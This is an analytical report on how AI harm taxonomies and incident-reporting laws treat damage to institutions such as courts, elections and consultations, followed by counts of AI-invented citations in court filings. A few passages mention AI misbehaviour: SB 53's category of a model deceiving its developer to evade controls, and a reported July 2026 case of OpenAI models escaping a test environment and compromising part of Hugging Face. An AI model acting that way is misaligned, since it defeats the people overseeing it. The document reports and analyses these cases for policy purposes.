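The AIAAIC repository's taxonomy comes closest to treating the institution as the victim, because it lists loss of institutional trust as a harm. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, define a harm as damage to third parties from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. They sort harms into nine types and 69 more specific harms. The "political and economic" type includes damage to political institutions. Its specific harms include electoral interference and "institutional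 trust loss", which means the erosion of trust in public institutions and the weakening of checks and balances, through causes such as disinformation or too much dependence on technology.

The taxonomy covers trust twice, with different definitions. It lists "loss of confidence/trust" under "reputational" harm, where it must involve a "misleading or unfair" change in how people see a person or organisation. If a newspaper accurately reports that a journal published fabricated reviews, readers' loss of confidence is fair and does not count. Loss of trust in the institutional category has no such condition, so if a court relies on bad software and the public trusts the court less as a result, an annotator could record a harm even though the public is right. Adding the words "misleading or unfair" to the institutional category would mostly fix this.

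Procedural integrity has no category of its own. If a judge unknowingly decides a case on an invented precedent and nobody ever notices, trust in the court is unchanged. The closest label is probably "loss of right to due process", which is a human rights harm to the losing party rather than to the court.

The AIAAIC taxonomy keeps the distinction between actual and potential harm that CSET dropped for intangible harms. A harm is actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. The rule is easy to apply, but it makes the classification depend on journalists' wording. If one reporter writes that a fake recording "shook faith in the election", annotators could classify a loss of trust as actual rather than potential, without a survey or any other evidence.

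Li and colleagues based their categories partly on the AIAAIC taxonomy and applied them to their 499 generative AI incidents. They define society as a large group of people "and their institutions", and found that political and economic harms fell on society in all but one case. But they mostly classified the false AI material that people presented in courts outside this category. Such material accounted for all but one of the incidents that they labelled as both a human rights harm and an AI hallucination, meaning a falsehood that the system presented as fact.

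This label is reasonable, since a litigant has a right to a fair hearing. But someone who measured damage to institutions by adding up the political harms could miss many of the court cases. Li and colleagues also recorded only the two harms they judged most severe in each incident, so they could not always add a label for harm to the court.

### Public interest, risk domains and societal harm

The OECD's list of harm types includes "harm to public interest". According to *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from AI speech generators, the OECD also classifies harms by their severity, scope and geographic scale. The "public interest" category treats the public as the victim, so damage to an institution such as an election matters because it harms people, who have an interest in a fair vote. This is close to Smuha's idea of societal harm. The category is also very broad. It covers a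 long power cut as well as a rigged vote, so a count of these harms would include more than harms to institutions.

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues AI risks from many published frameworks. Its domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues describe the taxonomy as a classification by harm, but its domains include "misinformation" and "malicious actors", which name a kind of content and a kind of culprit. None of the seven is about institutions. When misinformation affects an election, the election is the setting, and the label does not show who was harmed. This may be partly because the repository organises risks that people foresee, while an incident database records events. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between the two as an open problem.

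The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It groups harms into those to people, to organisations and to ecosystems. Harm to people includes societal harm, such as harm to democratic participation, so damage to an election is again treated as a way of harming people. An electoral commission could itself be a victim if its operations or reputation suffer, because it is an organisation. A shared practice such as voting matters only through the people who take part in it.

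Abercrombie and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight others and found that eight of the nine, including their own, covered political and economic harm, while only seven covered physical harm. The comparison doesn't show whether the taxonomies treat institutions as possible victims.

### One fake recording under six classifications

Suppose two days before an election, someone releases an AI-generated recording in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes. Thousands of people hear it. The candidate denies it, polling stations open as normal, and nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. The table gives the most likely classification under each scheme, based on that scheme's definitions.

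| Classification | Likely label | Who is harmed | Role of the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, general framework | Detrimental content; harm to democratic norms | Any entity, including an electoral authority | Possible victim |
| CSET, AIID version | Detrimental content; perhaps harm to democratic norms | A group that an annotator can describe, such as voters | Setting |
| AIAAIC | Electoral interference; defamation; impersonation | The candidate, the voters and the electoral process | Victim |
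| OECD | Harm to public interest | The public | Route to people |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Malicious actors; perhaps misinformation | Not specified | Setting |
| NIST | Societal harm, as a part of harm to people | People who take part in the vote | Route to people |

Electoral interference is the easiest of these labels to apply, because the AIAAIC definition requires only false information that "can" mislead voters or undermine trust in the process. The recording meets that definition as soon as it is released, even if nobody believes it. The label therefore shows that someone attacked the election but not that the attack did any damage, and all the labels in the table would be the same if the recording had decided the result.

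The liar's dividend is harder to classify. Suppose that a year later a different politician dismisses a genuine recording as fake, and gets away with it because people remember the earlier fake. The AIAAIC taxonomy has a plausible category for this, "information degradation", which includes people losing trust in accurate information. Under CSET's four conditions, the later event is probably not an AI harm, since no AI system made the genuine recording.

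### How far annotators agree

Two people can use the same taxonomy and still choose different labels. Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had occurred than about tangible harms, and agreed most consistently about deaths. In one incident they discuss, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered distress, which would make it a harm.

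A clearer definition would settle some disagreements between annotators but not all, because two annotators can accept the same facts and differ over what matters. For example, if everyone recognises a fake recording as a joke within an hour, one annotator may see a harm to democratic norms while another sees nothing worth logging.

Hoffmann and Frase do not say how often the annotators disagreed. A standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the amount that chance alone would produce:

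α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the annotators agreed no better than chance. If two annotators judge whether incidents damaged trust in an institution and disagree on 20% of them, alpha depends on how often each says yes. If each says yes half the time, chance would produce disagreement on about 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. If each says yes only about 11% of the time, chance would produce disagreement on about 20%, so alpha is roughly zero. For a rarely used category such as loss of trust, annotators can therefore agree on 80% of incidents and still show no real agreement on what the category means.

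Abercrombie and colleagues calculated alpha while testing the AIAAIC taxonomy. Between February and April 2024, their working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds, and revised definitions where annotators disagreed. They expect the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improves, but their paper gives no scores. The people who wrote the definitions also did the labelling. The group acknowledges that it has not yet tested the taxonomy with outsiders, who would presumably agree less with one another.

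Without such scores, small differences between counts mean little. If one year's records contain 40 losses of institutional trust and the next year's contain 50, the increase could come entirely from a change of annotators.

### An early count of harms

The first edition of CSET's taxonomy offers some evidence that incident databases record harms to institutions. In an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022), Sean McGregor of the AIID reported that harms to social and political systems, psychology and civil liberties made up more than half of the incidents recorded by then. Harms to physical health and safety made up 24%. He argued that existing safeguards, such as laboratory tests and independent certification, were ready to deal only with the physical harms.

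The counts on the AI Incident Database's CSETv0 page, which covers about 100 incidents, are broadly similar to McGregor's. Harm to social or political systems was the most common type, with 19 incidents, followed by psychological harm (18), physical harm (17), harm to civil liberties (16) and financial harm (12). The figure for physical harm is lower than McGregor's, perhaps because he used a different total.

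These figures are evidence that the database did record harm to institutions. The leading category was harm to the social or political system itself, which is no longer among the three kinds of intangible harm in CSETv1. However, the count provides little evidence about misuse, because annotators labelled 72 of the incidents as accidents and only 4 as deliberate or expected. Most of the harm came from systems that went wrong in the years before chatbots became popular. By contrast, Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their 499 generative AI incidents. The early harms were not necessarily serious either, since annotators rated the overall severity of 46 incidents as negligible.

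CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so nobody can extend its figures to the present. About four in five of the incidents in the AIID by mid-2026 have no CSET label. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a language model to label the AIID's reports. Its categories are based largely on CSET's, with additions that include "epistemic harm".

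### One shared taxonomy or several

The case for a shared taxonomy is that it would make counts comparable. Hoffmann and Frase warn that without one, analyses of different databases could lead to recommendations that can't be reconciled. Suppose one team classifies 40 incidents as political harms, 30 of which involve court filings that cite invented precedents. If another team reads the same reports but classifies those 30 as human rights harms, it will count only 10 political harms.

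Hoffmann and Frase propose a compromise in which each organisation would adapt a common framework to its needs and document every change, so that others could translate its labels back into those of the common framework.

Many differences between taxonomies are harmless because the taxonomies answer different questions. The AIID hosts both CSET's labels and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which classifies the technical causes of an incident. A fake precedent can be a rights harm under the first and a language model error under the second without conflict. For this reason, Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is less of a problem than having several definitions of an incident. A legal definition determines what people must report, so governments eventually have to reconcile different definitions, whereas one database can use several taxonomies at once.

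That argument is weaker when two taxonomies use the same word for different things. Hoffmann sorts incidents by how the harm came about and reserves "misuse" for users who intend harm, so the tenant's lawyer, who was careless, would not count. Li and colleagues separate malicious use from "improper use", which covers professionals who fail to check an AI system's output properly. They found 23 cases of improper use. Any estimate of how much harm comes from misuse will depend on whether those cases are included.

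A single taxonomy would also have to stay fixed for years to show a trend, while the harms keep changing. For example, a researcher cannot track "harm to social or political systems" from the first edition of CSET's taxonomy to the second. Sidhu and colleagues add that categories broad enough to cover everything without overlapping may be too coarse to be informative. "Harm to public interest" already seems to have this weakness.

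Until recently, the strongest practical objection to using several taxonomies was the labour involved. Abercrombie and colleagues spent hundreds of person-hours on theirs and doubt that volunteers can sustain the effort. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the AIID's taxonomies to the whole database. With language models, labelling every incident several times takes much less work, but a model's consistency does not show that its labels are right, especially for harms people disagree about.

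It is probably better to classify harms to institutions under several taxonomies and never add their totals together. The deposit case is a financial loss, a threat to a fair hearing and a burden on a court, and a single label would hide two of these. Recording the affected institution separately from the type of harm would help even more, and the AIID's editors can already do this in their lists of harmed parties. A researcher looking for damage to courts may do better to search those lists than the harm labels.

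## What AI laws count as a reportable harm

Incident databases depend heavily on what journalists cover. Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps, because they require companies to tell a regulator about harms that may never reach the news. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required such reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

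Two examples help test whether the European and American laws cover harm to institutions. In the first, a lobbying firm has a chatbot write 10,000 different comments on a proposed rule, then submits them to a ministry under the names of real people who never saw them. The second is the fake pre-election recording described earlier, in which a candidate appears to admit taking bribes.

### The EU's four serious harms

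The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to their health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

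The list closely resembles the OECD's, but it omits harm to "communities", the OECD term closest to institutions. Damage to a court or an election will therefore usually be reportable only if it also involves a breach of fundamental rights.

Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and policing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of an incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". If a report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights. An electoral commission would probably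 be told only if its government had listed it as one of those bodies.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the fundamental rights clause narrowly. Providers would have to report only breaches that significantly interfere, on a large scale, with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

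A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, and the draft mentions "the functioning of democratic institutions" as one such interest. The Commission says providers have to report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. Harm to democratic institutions therefore can't make an event reportable, but it can shorten the deadline from 15 days to two.

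### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". These include two that count only if they cause death or injury: loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.

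The remaining kind of reportable event in California's law requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that helps to deceive an electorate does not meet this definition.

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that legislators adopted California's definition in the final version.

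### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028. The regulation did not postpone the duty to report in Article 73, but it did postpone the criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably binds almost nobody for now. Even after the new dates, systems already on the market will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

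The Act has a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. This duty has applied since August 2025 under *Article 113*, but the article on fines for these providers took effect a year later.

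| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15, 10 or 2 days | In force, but with almost nobody to bind until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
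| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

The New York deadline comes from FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*.

The Commission's final guidance on what Article 73 means was due in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written around the time of the Omnibus, found that it had still not appeared.

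### The flood of comments

The American laws would not cover the 10,000 comments, because nobody died or was injured and no property was damaged. For the same reason, they would not cover the fake recording, even if it decided the election.

In the EU, Article 73 would not apply to the comments either. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, and public consultations are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer might have to report the comments under Article 55. That would depend on the fundamental rights clause, because even if the comments crashed the ministry's website for a week, that would not be an irreversible disruption.

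The most promising right is probably data protection, because the Charter protects personal data and the lobbying firm used real people's names without permission. But the clause protects the consultation only incidentally, since comments under invented names would mislead the ministry just as badly without breaching that right.

There was probably no "incident" either. The Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and its examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime. A chatbot that writes fluent comments on request is working as planned. The OECD's definition is wider here, because it covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction. The Commission's draft does not formally cover Article 55, so the AI Office could still adopt a wider reading for general-purpose models.

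Even if the flood were reportable, the developer might not know about it. It could perhaps see that someone had asked for thousands of comments, but not that they went to a ministry under false names. The ministry could discover this, but would have no duty to report it.

### The faked recording

Election tools are more likely to fall under Article 73, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Coverage depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for, so software sold for making persuasive robocalls to voters would probably qualify once the rules start in 2027, but the same voice-cloning technology sold for audiobooks would not.

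Harm caused by misuse can still be reportable under Article 73. The Commission would count harms from a system's intended purpose and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but not from wrong and unexpected use. Faking a politician's voice is surely a reasonably foreseeable misuse by now.

It can be hard to identify which right was breached, because the Charter protects the right to vote in European Parliament and municipal elections but has no equivalent for national parliamentary elections. The same recording could engage different rights depending on which election it targeted. The candidate's rights are easier to identify, since a cloned voice can involve personal data. Since August 2026, the Act has also required anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity to disclose that it is artificial. A campaign consultant who concealed this would break EU law, but it seems debatable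 whether the disclosure rule is "intended to protect fundamental rights".

The causation test also makes harm to a candidate easier to report than harm to an election. Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. A provider could easily conclude that the candidate would not have been impersonated without the voice-cloning system, but could rarely show that voters would have chosen someone else. Any report would probably describe a wrong to the candidate and mention the election only as background.

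The deposit case fits the definition better in one respect, because the chatbot did malfunction when it invented the precedents. The Charter also guarantees a fair hearing. But a single filing is hardly a large-scale interference with rights, and the high-risk category for justice covers tools for judges, not lawyers.

### Risks to society in the code of practice

The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of models with systemic risk in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through methods such as deception and personalised persuasion.

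Both test events fit that description fairly well, because voters are a large population and ministry officials make important decisions. Developers must analyse how far their model could contribute to such manipulation and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must also assign responsibility within the company for systemic risks, so somebody there should be answerable for the risk of manipulation.

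However, the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can write 10,000 comments or clone a voice, so a developer might reasonably conclude that its new model adds little to the danger.

Under the code, developers should also consider risks to "society as a whole", including risks to democratic processes, but must work out for themselves which of these risks their models pose. The phrase "society as a whole" comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and the definition of a serious incident has no equivalent. A developer may therefore have to consider beforehand whether its model could damage elections, but have no duty to report the damage if it happens.

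### Periodic assessment under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires regular risk assessments, whether or not a harmful event has occurred. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year the risks that their services create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce those risks and submit to an independent audit.

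Under this approach, a platform has to consider how fake recordings could affect an election even if none has appeared. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The case concerned whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks, so the Commission did not have to prove that any particular video had changed the result.

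The 10,000 comments would mostly fall outside the DSA because a ministry's consultation website is not an online platform of this kind. But the DSA may increasingly cover chatbots. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the European Union now starts its assessment of that system with the DSA assessments and audits.

The first assessments, published in late 2024, relied more on judgment than measurement. Platforms typically rated the likelihood and severity of a risk, described their safeguards and rated the risk that remained. In a 2025 brief, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign organisations, objected that the reports contained too little data to show whether the safeguards worked. It also thought platforms had concentrated on what users post and neglected the risks from design features such as recommendation algorithms.

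More data about moderation would only partly answer that criticism. If a platform removed 500 fake recordings one year and 1,000 the next, it might have become better at finding them, or there might have been twice as many. Neither figure measures how the recordings affected an election.

The AI Act has a similar weakness. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and that the code asks the same of model developers, but neither specifies how to analyse the results. From December 2027, some organisations will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments. A ministry might then have to assess its own AI system for sorting comments, but not the systems lobbyists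 use to write them.

### How narrow a trigger should be

The first argument for narrow triggers is legal certainty, because a company needs to know whether it has 15 days to file a report. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticized the Act's existing terms as undefined or vague. The Commission can at least propose that property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but nobody has an equivalent figure for harm to an election.

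Workload is another concern. The Commission argues that without a seriousness test, authorities could receive a stream of reports that require no action. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day, and software that looks for political deception wrongly flags one in 10,000. The developer would have to sort through 100,000 false alarms every day.

The most serious objection to a broad reporting trigger is probably that it could restrict free speech. A vague duty to report "harm to democracy" could lead companies to pass their users' lawful political speech, such as satire or organised letter-writing, to a government. When the European Union banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, it acknowledged that even this ban restricted free expression, and justified it partly on the grounds that it was narrowly tailored. A reporting duty restricts speech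 less than a ban does, but one aimed at political deception would be much harder to tailor.

Critics say the current reporting triggers miss too many harms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the EU's definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious, and that the American laws are narrower still. These laws also don't require the reports to be published, so a reported harm might add nothing to the public record.

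Narrow triggers have also left much uncertainty about what companies must report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the event was reportable but that future ones may not be. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, and that the law was not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies are now deciding how, when and what to report. A threshold that is uncertain for security breaches will be even less certain for damage to an election.

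Adding "harm to institutions" to the list of serious incidents would probably achieve little, because the duty to report would still fall on the companies that build AI. Sidhu and colleagues warn that providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and that finding them depends on reports from the people affected. Asking courts, ministries and electoral commissions to report what they find would make more sense. The ministry in the example knows how many comments arrived, and can write to the people whose names are on them to ask whether they sent any.

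## Counting breaches of procedure in courts, peer review and public consultations

Courts, journals and ministries can find many breaches of procedure in their own files, without surveying people about their trust in the institution. They can check matters of fact, such as whether a cited precedent exists or whether the person named on a comment sent it. A useful count needs a numerator (the breaches found), a denominator (the filings, reviews or comments that could have contained one), a known detection method and a rough estimate of how often that method is wrong. Most published counts lack at least one of these, usually the denominator.

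### Invented precedents

The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system had made up. The material is usually a false citation, but invented quotations and exhibits also qualify. The court must have discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and an opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved, which he calls a "judgment call".

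The numerator is therefore the number of decisions. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten fabricated precedents but adds one to the total, the same as a decision about a single fake. The deposit case would count only if the judge wrote about the chatbot, because Charlotin would have nothing to find if the judge silently ignored the two invented precedents.

The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October, with 1,492 of them in the United States. By Vaquill's count, people representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 for 2026.

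Other counts also show a steep rise. Note's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*, an unsigned summary that does not name the study's authors, reports 25 documented cases in American courts in early 2025, 249 in the last quarter of that year, and nearly as many in the first quarter of 2026. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* reported a sevenfold increase that year, based on its own analysis of court opinions.

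Part of the increase may come from better detection, since few judges in early 2023 had reason to suspect that a precedent might not exist, and now many do. A tenfold rise within a year is probably too large for better detection to explain fully, but nobody knows how much more often judges now check whether precedents exist.

### What to divide by

According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, federal courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits and 42,000 appeals a year, or roughly 85,500 filings a quarter. If all 249 cases from the last quarter of 2025 had been in federal courts, each in a different new suit or appeal, they would have affected about one in 340 of those filings.

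Both assumptions are wrong, because some of the cases were in state courts and others in lawsuits that began earlier. New lawsuits are also a poor denominator, because a single lawsuit gives the parties many chances to file a false citation. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, matched 46 million entries in federal court registers to 4.5 million civil cases, or about ten per case. Dividing by register entries would lower the rate from one in 340 to about one in 3,500, but many entries are routine notices or judges' orders. The best denominator would be the number of documents that cite legal authority, but courts don't generally publish that number.

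ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, a law firm's briefing, cites research that found signs of AI in more than 18% of complaints by self-represented people by 2026. If they bring about a third of the 300,000 civil suits, as they do of suits and appeals combined, a rough estimate is 18,000 AI-assisted complaints a year. This is about 20 times the number of entries Charlotin has found for self-represented people in all American courts since 2023. A complaint mainly sets out facts, and many of these may cite no precedents, so the gap does not show that courts miss 95% of the fakes.

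Researchers have measured how often chatbots produce faulty citations, but not how often courts receive them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. Early models invented or garbled about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a model from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

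The rates at which chatbots produce false citations would equal the rates in court filings only if nobody checked anything before filing. Comparing the two could still help to distinguish careless users from unreliable tools. If the share of false citations in filings rose while the rate for chatbots fell, that would mean more people were using chatbots or fewer were checking the citations.

### What the court counts miss

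Charlotin can list only decisions that someone publishes or sends to him. Matthew Lee, a London barrister who tracks British cases, told the Guardian that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower-court decisions are never published.

The number of cases counted depends heavily on the counting rule. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors along with related false citations, and warns that an entry does not establish that anybody used AI. In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism instead searched the year's published judgments from England and Wales for undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes one of the Bureau's cases that involved no invented precedent.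 A police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would secure the highest possible sentence.

| Count | What it includes | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Decisions that find or imply reliance on AI-invented material, and some unconfirmed cases | Worldwide | 2,184 by 10 October 2026 |
| Lee | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations | United Kingdom | 101 by early November 2026 |
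| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, in published judgments | England and Wales, 2026 only | At least 25 |
| Liu and colleagues | Filings with fabricated citations, partly from Charlotin's data | Mainly American | Over 1,000 by mid-2026 |

All these counts over-represent mistakes that are easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a precedent does not exist. Showing that a real precedent doesn't support the lawyer's argument takes much longer, because someone has to read the case. This second kind of error may do more damage, since a judge who finds that the case exists may check no further.

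Software could extend the search, but current tools raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about three in five alarms were false. The proportion would be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer than in the test set. A court could use such a tool to decide which citations a clerk should look up, but not to count breaches.

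False entries are a smaller problem than missed ones. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society checked 117 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and removed three (under 3%) as duplicates or misfiled. The check did not establish that AI was to blame in all of the other 114, because it accepted cases where a court only suspected AI.

### Showing that AI was the source

On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two precedents that don't exist. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and referred her for possible discipline, but made no finding about where the citations came from.

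Axis Intelligence's tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but gave "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their source, so the case should not have been in the tracker.

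The lawyer's denial doesn't prove much either. In an earlier Nebraska case, *Prososki v. Regan*, a justice asked a lawyer whether he had used AI to prepare a brief full of false citations. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* recounts that he said no, then admitted days later that he had. A person facing discipline has a motive to deny using AI, although people also invented citations before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 American court order that discusses an invented citation.

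This uncertainty is common. Vaquill found that the AI tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. Courts often have no reason to resolve the uncertainty, because lawyers have the same duty to check a citation whatever its source. A judge can therefore impose a penalty without establishing where the citation came from.

A case involving the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, raises the same difficulty. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons referred three times to a non-existent 2024 decision, *R v J*. She later said she had meant a real decision from 2009. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her attempt to explain the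 error "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome.

The judgment does not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) traces the link to AI to a Guardian report in November, in which the newspaper said it understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from legal research on the internet. An AI summary seems the most likely explanation, but someone relying on the judgment alone could not count the case as an AI incident.

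The case also shows that a breach can happen as early as the decision to prosecute. The invented precedent was part of the state's reasons for prosecuting a child, and his lawyers could not look it up until the CPS disclosed those reasons in October, almost six months later. If he had not challenged the decision, probably nobody outside the CPS would have noticed. Errors of this kind should be measured as a share of all decisions to prosecute, most of which no court reviews in this way.

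Trackers could avoid much of the attribution problem by publishing two totals, one for all invented citations and another for only those where a court found, or the person admitted, that AI was the source. *State v. Smith* and the CPS case would count only toward the first. The first total would measure the damage to procedure, and the second would set a minimum for AI's share. If the first total had been stable for decades and then rose sharply after chatbots appeared, that would also be evidence of AI's role, even if AI use wasn't confirmed in every case.

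### The cost in judges' time

Judges often complain about the time they lose to invented precedents, and one American court called it an "enormous waste of judicial resources". Figures for this lost time are harder to find, because courts don't usually log the hours spent on a particular citation.

Payments to the other side are a partial substitute. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) mentions a payment of $59,500 to an opposing law firm. In Vaquill's data, 158 of the American entries involving lawyers include a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These sums mix compensation for wasted work with penalties, which judges set partly to deter other lawyers, and none pays for the court's time.

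One invented precedent can take up a court's time repeatedly. In a Nevada lawsuit that Masnick (2026) describes, the defendant pointed out false citations in a motion. The plaintiff's lawyers did not correct the motion and filed a reply that misquoted other sources. They then filed corrected versions, but the corrected motion still cited a nonexistent case. The judge had to work through all the documents, hold a hearing and write a decision on penalties before doing any further work on the dispute itself.

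Even so, the known cases may account for the smaller part of the time courts lose. If each of the 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database took up 20 hours of a court's time, the total would be about 44,000 hours worldwide since 2023. If federal judges and their clerks spent the ten extra minutes from the earlier example on each of the 342,000 civil suits and appeals they receive annually, the total would be 57,000 hours every year in one court system. A time-use survey of clerks could replace the assumed ten minutes with a measured figure. It would be cheap, and would probably reveal more about the harm to courts than another thousand database entries.

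### Invented references in science

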